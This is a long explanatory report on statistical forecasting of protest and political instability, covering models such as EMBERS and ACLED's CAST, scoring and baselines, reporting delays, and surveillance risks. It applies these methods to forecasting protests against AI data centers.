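Beger and colleagues wanted to forecast irregular leadership changes, in which a leader gains or loses power outside the country's rules, for example through a coup or under pressure from mass protests. In their data, the row for Ukraine in February 2014 has a 1 for this outcome, because President Viktor Yanukovych fled that month, and the row for January has a 0. Only 45 such changes occurred in thirteen years, so fewer than one row in 500 has a 1.

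Predictors have to come from before the month being forecast, and they have to change over time to help with timing. Predictive Heuristics' *The right kind of variance* (2014), a blog post on political forecasting, uses GDP as an example. GDP per person differs enormously between countries but usually changes by only a few percent a year within a country. It can help show which countries are at risk, but not which month unrest will come.

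Beger and colleagues used a split-population model, which estimates separately whether a country is at risk at all and, if it is, when a change is likely. Slow-changing factors such as wealth mostly help estimate the risk, and faster-changing ones such as rising protest help estimate the timing.

Researchers then fit the model to earlier years, by finding the predictor weights that best match what happened, and test it on later years. They shouldn't choose the test months at random. Ukraine's protests ran from November 2013 to February 2014, so a model fitted to December and February would do well on January partly because it had used February's data, which a real forecaster wouldn't have had. A fair test also uses the data as they stood at the time of the forecast, because projects such as ACLED add and correct events later.

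On May 8, 2014, Beger and colleagues delivered forecasts for April to September. They ranked Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand among the countries most at risk. Thailand's army seized power two weeks later. One coup isn't enough to judge a model, so researchers score many forecasts together.

### Scores and baselines

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. Here it is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen month in which unrest broke out than to a randomly chosen month in which it didn't. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the two correctly has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, a model that gave every outbreak a 3 percent chance and every quiet month 2 percent would have a perfect AUC, even though its forecasts would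 be too low to prompt anyone to prepare.

The Brier score measures the probabilities themselves:

B = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Rare events make almost any Brier score look good. If surges occur in 5 percent of months, someone who forecasts 5 percent every month, without looking at any data, will score 0.0475.

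Both scores therefore need a baseline for comparison, and the hardest baselines to beat are often those that repeat the recent past. VIEWS, a research project that forecasts armed conflict, used several baselines in a contest. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) explains that teams had to predict the number of battle deaths in every country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and that the organizers scored the predictions as the results came in. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), one baseline predicted zero deaths everywhere, another repeated the last observed figure, and a third, called conflictology, treated each of a country's past twelve monthly figures as equally likely to recur.

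Suppose a state had 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 1 data center protests in the past twelve months. The conflictology baseline would give an 8 in 12 chance of no protests next month, 2 in 12 of one, 1 in 12 of two and 1 in 12 of five. This baseline is often hard to beat on average, but it gives no chance of six or more protests, so it can never predict a record month. A forecaster who cares about surges should compare the model with the baseline on record months as well as on average.

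### How many alarms are false

To act on a forecast, people usually need a cutoff above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose that surges occur in 5 percent of months, and that a model catches 80 percent of them but also gives an alarm in 10 percent of quiet months. In 1,000 months, the results would be:

| | Surge | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
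| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (about 30 percent) are correct, even though the model's AUC of 0.85 is good by the usual standards. Most alarms are false because quiet months outnumber surges nineteen to one.

The alarms are still informative. The chance of a surge is 5 percent in an average month, 30 percent after an alarm and about 1 percent without one. Forecasting 30 percent after an alarm and 1 percent otherwise would give a Brier score of 0.038, which is 20 percent better than forecasting 5 percent every month. Treating each alarm as a certain surge and every other month as certain calm would give a score of 0.105, more than twice as bad as the constant 5 percent forecast.

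Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of a surge is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose that extra staff for traffic and first aid cost a city $10,000 a month and save it $50,000 if a surge comes. With a 30 percent chance of a surge after an alarm, the expected saving is about $15,000, so hiring them is worthwhile. Without a forecast, the expected saving would be only $2,500. If the staff cost $20,000, hiring them would not be worthwhile even after an alarm.

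An alarm that is right 30 percent of the time is good enough for cheap and harmless steps, such as booking a larger room for a hearing or keeping a reporter free. It would be a poor reason to close a public building or refuse a permit, because that would restrict people's right to protest and the predicted surge usually wouldn't happen.

### Models of instability and uprisings

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, built one of the best-known early-warning models, for a task force that the CIA funds. They tried to forecast, two years ahead, the start of civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democracy or state authority, all of which are far rarer than protests. They excluded peaceful transitions to democracy, so the revolution in East Germany isn't among their 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003.

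Instability began in only 1.9 percent of country-years, so Goldstone and colleagues borrowed the case-control method from medicine, in which researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. For each of the 117 outbreaks with usable data, they randomly chose three stable countries from the same region and year. Then they looked for conditions that distinguished the two groups two years before the outbreaks.

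The final model used four predictors. The strongest was the type of government. Partial democracies with factionalism, meaning winner-take-all struggles between hostile blocs, had odds of instability about 37 times those of full autocracies. The other predictors were infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports and many other candidates added nothing useful, and neural networks did not do substantially better than the simple model.

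Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well the model would have forecast outbreaks from 1995 to 2004, refitting it every year with only earlier data. Flagging the riskiest fifth of countries would have caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks. It would also have flagged 233 country-years in which no outbreak followed, so only 7 percent of the flags would have been correct, about four times the base rate.

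The test covered only countries that were stable at the time, so a baseline that repeated the recent past would have predicted no instability. It would have been right for 98 percent of country-years, compared with 81 percent for the model, but would have missed every outbreak.

Some of the false alarms were merely early. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the top tenth of risk became unstable within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. The model did slightly better with data from one year before an outbreak, but still classified 75 percent of cases correctly with data from four years before. This makes it useful for deciding which countries to watch, but a model that works nearly as well four years ahead as one year ahead must depend on lasting conditions and not on whatever sets off a crisis.

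The case-control method can also make a model look better than it is. In the matched sample, 87 percent of the country-years in the riskiest tenth led to instability. In the more realistic test, about 11 percent did, or 14 outbreaks in some 125 country-years. The rate was lower mainly because outbreaks made up less than 2 percent of the cases an analyst would have faced, compared with a quarter of the matched sample.

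Even the realistic test was less strict than it looks, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their four predictors using data through 2003, which included most of the test period. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) later tested the model on other periods in *The Future is a Moving Target*. They found that its predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the years of the original test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The 2011 uprisings in Arab autocracies don't fully explain the decline, and Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

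They found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings that Chenoweth had helped to build. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015) had compared predictors from four theories: grievances, modernization, resource mobilization and political opportunity. Political opportunity predicted uprisings best, even on data that had not been used to fit the model, though grievances and resources had some predictive power too. Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest predictors from all four theories to forecast major uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They took this as a reason to pay more attention to what people choose to do and less to the conditions they live under.

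This result is more relevant to AI protest than Goldstone and colleagues' success, because uprisings depend on many people deciding to take part. A simple baseline that assumed no change would have done no better, since an uprising starts after a period without one.

Adding more data has not solved the problem. In *Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021), the International Monetary Fund economists Redl and Hlatshwayo applied machine learning to more than 340 economic, social and political indicators for 125 countries. Their model's forecasts for the following year were correct about two thirds of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often unrest occurred. If it occurred in one country-year out of ten, always predicting calm would be right 90 percent of the time. Existing unrest was among the strongest predictors, along with food price inflation and mobile phone use, so the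 fairest baseline would be a forecast that each country will have as much unrest next year as this year.

### Current forecasts from ACLED and VIEWS

ACLED publishes weekly forecasts from a system called CAST. They cover battles, explosions and violence against civilians, but not protests, according to ACLED's *CAST methodology*. Recent protest counts are one of the inputs, along with recent violence, population, infant mortality and events such as peace talks.

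CAST forecasts the number of violent events in each of the next six four-week periods for each province, each country and the world. It uses boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each designed to correct errors that the earlier ones left. The forecasts for a country's provinces may not add up to the forecast for the country, so a further step adjusts all of them until they do. ACLED bases the high and low scenarios on how large the errors would have been in the past.

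CAST predicted 14,583 violent events worldwide for May 2025, which was 1,184 too few, an error of 8 percent (ACLED 2025). It did much worse for individual countries. Among those with at least 20 violent events that month, only five came within 5 percent of the forecast. ACLED's earlier reports list six such countries for April and four for March. Errors in different countries partly cancel out in the world total. In May, for example, the forecasts were too low for India, Palestine and Ukraine and too high for Iraq.

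Even the 8 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Wars seldom start or stop everywhere at once, so repeating April's total might have come just as close. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says in *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* that past conflict is the best predictor of conflict. Beside each forecast, the CAST dashboard shows a moving average of as many recent months as the user chooses. Comparing the errors of the two would show how much the model's other inputs improve its forecasts.

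The forecasts that VIEWS (2026) released in May 2026 extend further ahead, to April 2029, but they cover armed conflicts that involve a government, not protests.

More complex models don't necessarily beat a simple baseline. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) tested several language models that forecast conflict from news reports up to six months ahead, against a baseline much like conflictology. Some clearly beat the baseline, and one was only slightly better. A version built on Mistral, which had many more parameters than the others, did substantially worse than the baseline. News reports contain clues about the future, such as the date of an election, but they become less informative the further ahead the forecast goes.

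*From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) forecasts road blockades in Bolivia. It is designed to measure how much news text adds to Prophet, a program that splits past counts into a trend and seasonal patterns. Researchers should run the same comparison for AI protest. If adding news about data centers doesn't improve forecasts based on last month's count and the time of year, there is little reason to include it.

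### Applying the methods to protest against AI

Goldstone and colleagues' model cannot distinguish between American counties because all four of its predictors describe a whole country. Loudoun County, Virginia, and Tyler, Texas, would get the same risk estimate. Most existing models forecast violence or challenges to a national government, while a data center dispute usually involves a company, a county board and people who may be content with the political system.

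Data on protests against AI are also far scarcer. Goldstone and colleagues had 117 outbreaks from nearly half a century, or about 17 for each of the seven weights in their model. At that ratio, the 75 data center demonstrations that ACLED recorded from January to April 2026 would be enough to estimate only four weights, or one if they came from just 25 disputes.

Counties are a poor unit for most purposes. The United States has about 3,100 of them, which makes about 12,400 county-months over those four months. At most 0.6 percent of these county-months had a demonstration, even if no two demonstrations fell in the same county and month. At that rate, a model that caught 80 percent of the county-months with a demonstration and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest would produce about twenty false alarms for every correct one.

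It makes more sense to forecast protest only where a company has proposed a data center. Protests are common enough there to model, with between 2.5 and 7.5 demonstrations per 100 projects over the four months, depending on which count of projects is used. Clionadh Raleigh, the political scientist who heads ACLED, gives another reason to focus on individual sites. She describes data center protests as rooted in a locality and more successful than most recent American protests (Raleigh 2026, *Raleigh Report*).

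A first model could estimate the chance, p, of at least one protest over a project in the next three months:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + 1.2V + 1.5R

V is 1 if a local board will vote on the project in that time, and R is 1 if residents protested against it in the previous three months. Otherwise each is 0. The left side is a standard way of keeping the probability between 0 and 1. With these invented weights, the model gives the following forecasts:

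| Vote ahead | Recent protest | Chance of a protest |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | 14% |
| No | Yes | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | 43% |

Researchers could estimate real weights from permit applications, board calendars and protest data. They could fit the model to projects proposed before 2026 and test it on later ones. To see whether V improves the forecasts, they could compare the model with one that contains only R, the baseline that repeats the recent past. With more data, they could add the project's size, its distance from the nearest homes or its demand for water. Since the relationships behind instability have changed over time, they should repeat the test every year instead of relying on one good result.

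Researchers need to compile the list of projects as carefully as the list of protests. If they take it from news reports, it will include too many contested projects, because uncontested ones rarely make the news, and the model will overestimate the risk of protest. Permit applications are a better source. Researchers who don't have time to look up the details of a thousand projects could use the case-control method and compare each project that drew a protest with three that didn't. They would then have to correct the model's predicted probabilities for the true share of projects with protests.

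A project announced last month may have had no protests only because its opponents haven't organized yet, so treating it as a quiet case would understate the risk. The kind of model that Beger and colleagues used can allow for this, because it separates projects that will probably never draw a protest from those that haven't drawn one yet. A canceled project should stay in the data only until the day it was canceled.

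The model would forecast recorded protests, so projects near a local newspaper might wrongly appear to be at higher risk. If coders used the forecasts to decide where to search, they would find more protests in the places the model rated as risky, and its accuracy would appear to improve in later tests. A developer who saw a high forecast might also move the site or offer residents a better deal. The protest might then never happen, and the forecast would look wrong.

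Researchers can add up the projects' probabilities to make a national forecast. Suppose 800 of 1,000 projects have neither a vote ahead nor a recent protest, 150 have only a vote, 40 have only a recent protest and 10 have both. The model predicts protests over about 71 projects in the next three months. If 150 of the 800 also had votes scheduled, the prediction would rise to about 85. Forecasters could anticipate such an increase because boards publish their calendars. But the model would have missed the July 18 protests in places where no decision was pending.

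## How well announcements, online activity and recent events predict protest

HumansFirst announced its July 18 protests a month ahead, so anyone who read the announcement knew the date without a statistical model. Other short-term signals, such as a jump in searches for "protest" or a rally the week before, can help predict when protests will happen.

### Live warnings in Latin America

The longest public test of such signals began in November 2012, when a system called EMBERS started issuing warnings of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, paid for it. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues explain in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) that the system emailed about 40 warnings a day to MITRE, a separate research organization. MITRE's analysts compared the warnings, which nobody could change once they were sent,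 with protests that newspapers later reported.

Each warning gave a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest, their reason and a probability. Five models produced the warnings:

| Model | What it used | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | Announcements that mention a future date | News, blogs, Twitter, Facebook |
| Volume | Daily counts of protest words, exchange rates, use of the anonymous browser Tor, machine-coded events | Twitter, news, blogs, GDELT and others |
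| Query expansion | New words that people use alongside "protest" | Twitter |
| Cascades | Posts on a topic that spread from users to their followers | Twitter |
| Baseline | Combinations of place, reason, group and weekday that had recurred in the past three months | MITRE's list of protests |

Query expansion can find protest causes that nobody listed in advance. In Venezuela in 2014, it picked up protests over a toilet paper shortage. A final step merged duplicate warnings and dropped those likely to score badly.

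MITRE scored each warning that matched a real protest from 0 to 4:

QS = DS + LS + ES + PS

The four parts are for the date, the location, the reason for the protest (including whether it turned violent) and the group of people involved. Each is worth up to 1. The date score is

DS = 1 − min(d, 7) / 7

where d is the number of days between the predicted and actual dates. A warning that was two days off but otherwise right would score 5/7 + 3, or about 3.7.

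Some rules were generous. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it took place. If people rallied on Monday and the paper reported it on Wednesday, a warning sent on Tuesday would count as a day early. Under the looser of two matching rules, a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. Even in a country as large as Brazil, a warning for the wrong city could therefore count as correct, though with a lower quality score.

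Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report how the system did in three years of scoring:

| Time since the start | Average lead time | Precision | Recall | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.9 days | 0.59 | 0.80 | 2.57 |
| 24 months | 7.5 days | 0.94 | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| 36 months | 9.8 days | 0.87 | 0.79 | 3.4 |

These results are good, even allowing for the rules. The quality score fell short of IARPA's target every time because a warning had to get four things right at once.

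Much of EMBERS's accuracy came from patterns in past protests. In the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined most closely, the baseline model, which used only data on past protests, had a quality score of 3.0, and the five models together had 3.11. A similar forecast based on the previous three months did about as well as EMBERS in a quiet month such as November 2013. In months with major uprisings, when a forecast is most useful, EMBERS scored nearly half a point higher, so the extra data were worth having.

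EMBERS still missed the start of its biggest case, the Brazilian protests of June 2013. A rise in bus fares set them off, and they drew millions of people. After missing the initial increase in protests, EMBERS correctly forecast that they would multiply and spread. About 68 percent of its warnings in that period came from the planned-protest model, which could use announcements once people began organizing.

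Trouble reading dates may explain two later failures. Mexican protesters chose December 1, 2014, the anniversary of their president's inauguration, and wrote the date as "#1Dmx". EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest that day but not its size or the cities involved, perhaps because its software couldn't read a date in that form. In March 2015 it underestimated protests in which about a million Brazilians took part. Its developers had translated a set of date rules from Spanish into Portuguese, and the translated rules didn't work well. A current language model should be able to read both kinds of date, but that wouldn't help with the bus fare protests, because at first there was little to read.

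### Finding announcements automatically

Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media*, looked for advance notice of 288 Latin American protests and found it for 225 (78 percent). Another 49 were spontaneous, and the rest were unclear.

The planned-protest model in EMBERS first searched for phrases such as "plan to strike", using 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets. It kept a message only if the same sentence mentioned a future date. Then it worked out the calendar date, so that "Friday" in a tweet from Tuesday, June 10, became June 13. Finally, it chose a location, which is difficult because an article may name several cities and "Los Angeles" could be in California, Chile or Argentina.

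The results for March 2014 differed by source:

| Source | Precision | Recall | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and blogs | 0.69 | 0.35 | 4.6 days |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.15 | 2.8 days |
| Facebook | 0.74 | 0.03 | 2.4 days |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.51 | 4.1 days |

The three separate recall figures add up to 0.53, almost the same as the combined figure, so the sources found almost entirely different protests. But in Madison, the two daily newspapers mostly covered the same protests. Twitter's precision was probably high partly because a rule excluded tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.

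If 78 percent of protests had advance notice and the program found 51 percent of all protests, it missed at least a third of those it could have found. Recall was 0.69 in Venezuela, 0.27 in Mexico and 0.03 in El Salvador. Muthiah and colleagues attribute the differences to lighter use of social media in smaller countries, but that doesn't explain the low recall in Mexico.

The precision figures may be too low for small protests. MITRE's list came from newspapers, so an announced rally that took place but that no newspaper reported would count as a false alarm. That would matter for data center protests, many of which draw a few dozen people. Announcements also predict turnout poorly, as the rally of a dozen people in Tyler, Texas, showed.

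In their 2016 review, Muthiah and colleagues ran EMBERS without some of its sources to find out which mattered most to the system as a whole. Without social media, recall fell by 33 percent, while average lead time rose by 30 percent. The average probably rose because the system lost short-notice warnings from Twitter, not because it learned of any protest sooner. With social media alone, recall fell by only 14 percent, but lead time fell by 55 percent. Announcements in the news therefore contributed most of the early warning, and social media added many protests that the news had not mentioned in advance.

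### What researchers can still repeat

Researchers outside the social media companies could not easily rebuild EMBERS today. It searched public Facebook event pages, which Facebook stopped allowing in 2018, and collected tweets in bulk, which Twitter (now X) stopped allowing for free in 2023. Two of the five models ran on tweets alone. Researchers could still build the baseline and the news half of the planned-protest model, and the 2014 test suggests that news and blogs would predict about a third of protests, four or five days ahead.

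*Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025) describes such a system, which uses only Indian news. Organizers' websites and mailing lists could replace some of the lost posts about small American protests, but someone would have to find each group first.

The older results from social media are also hard to judge. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review, cites a model based on the blogging site Tumblr with a precision of 95.6 percent and an average lead time of 4.8 days. But the review questions whether models trained on periods of heavy unrest would predict anything in everyday use. Little work at the time covered Western countries.

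Google still publishes search data through Google Trends, but as relative values rather than counts. Trends takes a random sample of searches, sets the busiest hour in the chosen period to 100 and scales the other hours to match. If each week is charted separately, the word "protest" therefore reaches 100 every week, even when hardly anyone searches for it.

Timoneda and Wibbels (2022), in *Spikes and Variance*, got around this by measuring how steady the interest was. They downloaded every possible seven-day period in three months, so that most hours appeared in seven overlapping samples, and averaged the scores for each hour. Then they calculated the coefficient of variation:

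CV = σ / μ

where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation over 12 hours. Suppose four hours have scores of 0, 100, 0 and 60. The average is 40 and CV is about 1.06, which is typical of a few stray searches. Scores of 35, 40, 45 and 40 have the same average, but CV is only 0.09. Many people must be searching for the scores to be that steady, so a low CV suggests that a protest may be coming.

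They tested the method on 130 American protests from the Crowd Counting Consortium's data for 2017 to 2019 and 133 comparison cases, in which a metropolitan area had gone three months without a protest. The two groups began to differ one to two weeks before the protests. The researchers predicted each tenth of the cases from the other nine tenths, and their forecasts were more accurate than earlier ones based on Twitter or slow-changing social conditions.

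This result is promising, but the test was easier than real forecasting. About half of the cases were protests. Protests are rarer in everyday use, so there would be many more false alarms. The comparison cases may also have differed too much from the protest cases. A metropolitan area that goes three months without a protest is probably small, and scores in small places fluctuate because few people search. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from distinguishing large cities from small ones. A fairer test would compare each city with itself in other weeks.

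*Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent* (Oswald, 2026) used another open source, Wikipedia, to predict monthly protests in 93 autocracies. It tracked edits to 48 kinds of country-specific pages, on subjects such as women's rights and censorship. Adding the edits to a model of past protest often improved its forecasts. The idea is that disputes over a subject's page precede or accompany public disputes about the subject. Edits are unlikely to help predict protests over county zoning, because a local zoning dispute rarely has its own page. Even in Oswald's national data, most pages had one edit or none in a typical month.

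### When one protest leads to another

Recent protests are themselves a signal, because people who see or hear about one may hold another. Researchers describe this with a Hawkes process, a model first developed for earthquakes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In its simplest form, the expected rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + α × Σ e^(−(t − tᵢ) / τ)

Here μ is the background rate, the rate when there have been no recent protests. The sum is over all earlier protests, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each protest initially raises the rate by α, and τ sets how slowly that increase fades.

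Suppose a state has a background rate of 0.2 protests a day, each protest adds 0.1, and τ is 5.8 days. The effect of a protest then falls by 16 percent a day and halves in about four days. Protests one, three and six days ago would add 0.084, 0.060 and 0.036 to today's expected rate, bringing it to about 0.38, nearly double the background rate.

Over time, each protest leads directly to α × τ others, here 0.58. Those lead to more, for a total of about 1.4 extra protests. If α × τ were greater than 1, the model would predict endless growth.

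The value of 5.8 days comes from *The statistical and dynamic modeling*, a study by Bahid, Kutsenko and colleagues (2024) of the Euromaidan protests in Ukraine. The protests began in November 2013 after President Yanukovych's government suspended an agreement with the European Union. The researchers used a Ukrainian research center's catalog of 6,627 events, about half of them linked to Euromaidan, to try to predict the daily number of events in each region.

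The simple formula fitted badly because it treated all regions alike. The fit improved when Bahid and colleagues let protest in one region affect the others and counted only a region's busiest days as triggers. Activity in Kyiv drove much of the activity in other regions. They concluded that protest spread more readily between regions that voted alike than between neighboring regions. Their scores make this less certain, because a model based on distance, with a different cutoff for busy days, fitted better than the final model based on voting. On their main measure of fit, where lower is better, the distance model scored −1,615 and the voting model −1,583.

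More protests tended to occur shortly after days with many injuries and, with a longer delay, after police repression. This is consistent with force leading to more protest, though a worsening conflict could have increased both. Bahid and colleagues also estimate that each event with repression was associated with 1.19 more events that day, but most of that increase is automatic because the daily total includes that event.

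The study describes the protests better than it shows whether they could have been forecast. Its final model uses ten turning points that the researchers identified afterwards, such as the beating of a journalist, and they didn't test the model on later protests. The data also leave out nearly everything from January and February 2014, when the movement brought down the president.

Protests with a common cause can look contagious in a Hawkes model. The 142 protests on July 18 happened together because HumansFirst had set the date, but a model with the invented numbers above would treat each as a trigger and predict about 82 more as a direct result. A forecaster should enter a day of action as a single external event, then check whether local protests increased in the following weeks. News coverage can also make protests look contagious if reporters look for other rallies after a dramatic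 one. Because the model relies on earlier protests, it can forecast how a wave will continue but not which place without recent protests will start one.

### Why the latest weeks look too quiet

A model that relies on recent protests also needs a complete count of them, but counts for the latest weeks are never complete because some protests enter a dataset days after they happen and others months later. This reporting delay is a separate problem from protests that no source ever mentions, since the delayed protests are eventually added.

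In a March 2026 study, Razakason and colleagues measured the delay for African events by downloading ACLED's data every Sunday for 11 months and noting when each event first appeared. They had to save every version because ACLED changes a record's date stamp whenever it edits the record. The data downloaded on June 30, 2024 had 445 events for the week of June 17. By December, the data had 870 events for that week, so the June count had missed nearly half of them.

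More than half of all events appeared within two weeks, and protests appeared fastest. Records arrived sooner from democracies than from autocracies. Delays for American protests are therefore probably shorter, but the study didn't measure them. Delays can differ between neighboring countries and between regions of one country, so researchers shouldn't apply a figure from one place to another.

ACLED sometimes adds old records in bulk. On one day in January 2025, it added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old. A chart of events by the date they were added would show a large spike that day.

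Razakason and colleagues describe the delays but don't offer a correction. The simplest is to divide the recorded number by the share that is usually in by then:

N = n / s

where n is the number recorded so far, s is the usual share and N is the estimated total. If 60 percent of events are usually recorded within a week, 30 recorded events imply about 50. Statisticians call this nowcasting, and they used more elaborate versions of it to estimate COVID-19 infections from late reports.

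An invented case shows how delay can hide the start of a surge. Here 60 percent of protests are recorded within one week, 80 percent within two, 90 percent within three and all of them within four:

| Week | Protests held | Share recorded by now | Recorded by now | Recorded after one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks ago | 30 | 100% | 30 | 18 |
| Three weeks ago | 30 | 90% | 27 | 18 |
| Two weeks ago | 40 | 80% | 32 | 24 |
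| Last week | 50 | 60% | 30 | 30 |

Protest has grown by two thirds, but the numbers recorded by now (30, 27, 32 and 30) look flat. Dividing each number by its share recovers the growth. The last column, which gives the count for every week at the same age, also rises by two thirds, from 18 to 30. A researcher who has saved the weekly releases can make this second comparison without estimating any shares.

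The corrected figure is uncertain because chance affects how many records arrive in time. If 50 protests took place and each had a 60 percent chance of being in the data after a week, the estimate would usually fall between about 39 and 61. A forecaster should use that whole range, since a model that treats the 30 recorded protests as the true count will also predict too little protest for the following week.

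A surge in protests can also change how long coders take to record them. Suppose there are 50 protests in a week, and the correction assumes that coders record 60 percent within the first week. If they have so much to read that they record only 40 percent, the count would be 20 and the corrected estimate 33, which looks like an ordinary week. A famous day of action could have the opposite effect, because everyone reports it at once and coders may enter it first. If they recorded 45 of the 50 within a week, the corrected estimate would be 75. Projects could help by publishing how many articles are waiting for a coder.

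### Use by police and companies

Early warning of a protest is also useful to people who want to stop it. Police could detain organizers the night before, and a developer could move a hearing to a time when few residents can attend. Some of this work was designed for officials. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* extracts the people and organizations behind a protest and aims to help officials maintain law and order. Agarwal (2015), in *Applying Social Media Intelligence for Predicting and Identifying On-line Radicalization*, treats detecting protest plans and detecting extremist content as related problems for law enforcement analysts.

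Companies sell similar services. LifeRaft's marketing page on monitoring open sources, *5 ways demonstration hypervigilance begins with help from OSINT*, recommends tracking the location of protest leaders and crowds.

EMBERS' developers acknowledged that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse such systems. They said the answer was building accountable institutions, "not outlawing science". They argued that a government that expects a protest might deal with the grievance first, and that better information about what people want might even lead a dictatorship to negotiate. That may happen sometimes, but a dictatorship could also use the information to decide whom to arrest.

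One of their own examples shows the danger of naming people in forecasts. EMBERS forecast a violent protest in Caracas on February 18, 2014, and the warning listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the main people involved. López surrendered to the authorities at a rally in Caracas that day and spent more than three years in a military prison. Nothing suggests that the forecast contributed to this, and his name was widely reported in the news. But a system that writes such summaries automatically would also name a less famous organizer.

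A common and good answer to the worry about watching individuals is that forecasting doesn't require personal data. Google Trends gives one score for a whole metropolitan area, and a model of data center protests could use counts by county. Using only such aggregate data would rule out work such as *Predicting Online Protest Participation of Social Media Users* (Ranganath, 2016), which predicted whether a particular Twitter user's next post would declare support for a protest during Nigerian elections.

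Forecasting protest by county instead of by person protects people less where few of them protest. If one group opposes a data center in a county and a dozen people turn up, a forecast for the county is in effect a forecast about them. A company could also use the county forecast to decide where to buy the kind of tracking that LifeRaft describes. And officials can refuse a permit or fill a square with police without knowing anyone's name.

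Protest forecasts can draw on personal data even when they only output a count. Detecting planned protests requires reading what organizers write, and EMBERS recorded which messages led to each warning. Researchers can use that record to check a forecast, but police could also use it to find whoever posted the call to protest.

Researchers can lower these risks by deleting names and messages once they have extracted the date and place, and by combining counties with few protests into larger areas. Publishing the forecasts would at least give residents and reporters the same information as the police and the developer. Police could still build their own system, because announcements have to be public to attract a crowd. Researchers add the most risk when they forecast protests that nobody has announced, because the people involved may not yet have decided to go public.

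## Which indicators would signal a surge of protest against AI

HumansFirst announced data center protests in 125 places for July 18, 2026, and Reuters reported 142. Forecasters have to decide whether a day like that counts as a surge before they can look for early warnings of one.

### A measurable definition

Researchers could define a surge as any four-week period in which

E > E₉₅ and C > C₉₅

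where E is the number of protest events and C is the number of counties that had at least one. E₉₅ and C₉₅ are the 95th percentiles of a forecast that researchers publish before the period begins, using data from the previous year. The forecast gives a 95 percent chance that the number will be no higher than its 95th percentile. Counting counties as well as events keeps one bitter dispute with ten rallies from looking like a national surge.

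ACLED's figures for early 2026 show why four weeks is a better period than one for detecting a surge. ACLED recorded at most about 45 demonstrations against data centers from January through March, or 3.5 a week. If demonstrations were independent, about 95 percent of weeks at that rate would have seven or fewer. April averaged seven a week, so a typical April week would not have counted as a surge even though the rate had doubled. Over four weeks, the forecast would be 14 demonstrations, with a 95th percentile of 20. April had about 28, which would have counted as a surge.

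But demonstrations cluster. If each dispute led to three demonstrations in the same four weeks, the 95th percentile would be about 26, and April's count of 28 would only just exceed it. A small increase in reporting would then be enough to reverse the result. If the probability that a demonstration was reported had risen by a third in April, the adjusted count would be 21 (28 divided by 1.33). The forecast also needs a full year of data, because three winter months are a poor guide to a normal April.

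Some signals will be false even if the underlying rate of protest doesn't change. A weekly test would produce two or three false signals a year, because 5 percent of 52 weeks is 2.6. A four-week test would produce about two every three years, and fewer if both counts have to exceed their thresholds.

Researchers should track days of action in a separate series that records the number of places, the share of events confirmed, and the typical crowd size. They should also exclude days of action from the data used for forecasting. If the 142 protests of July 18 were included, the forecast for July 2027 would be so high that researchers could miss a real surge in local protest.

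This definition works badly for protests over AI itself, which are too rare. If there were six a year, three in one four-week period would count as a surge, even if each drew five people. Crowd size is a better signal. The largest known march of this kind, in London, drew a few hundred people, so a march of several thousand would be far larger than any known before it.

### Ten possible warning signs

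In this table, "tested" means researchers have compared the indicator with actual protests, though not with protests against AI. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from other movements, and "conjectural" means there is a plausible reason to expect a connection but little other support for it.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Probable lead time | Supporting evidence | Main cause of false alarms | Status |
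|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced actions and host sign-ups | Organizers' websites and maps | One to ten weeks | Announcements gave EMBERS much of its early warning in Latin America | Events that draw a handful of people or never happen | Tested |
| New local groups | Data Center Watch, local social media | Months | Resources had some power to predict national uprisings | Groups that sue, lobby or stop meeting | Borrowed |
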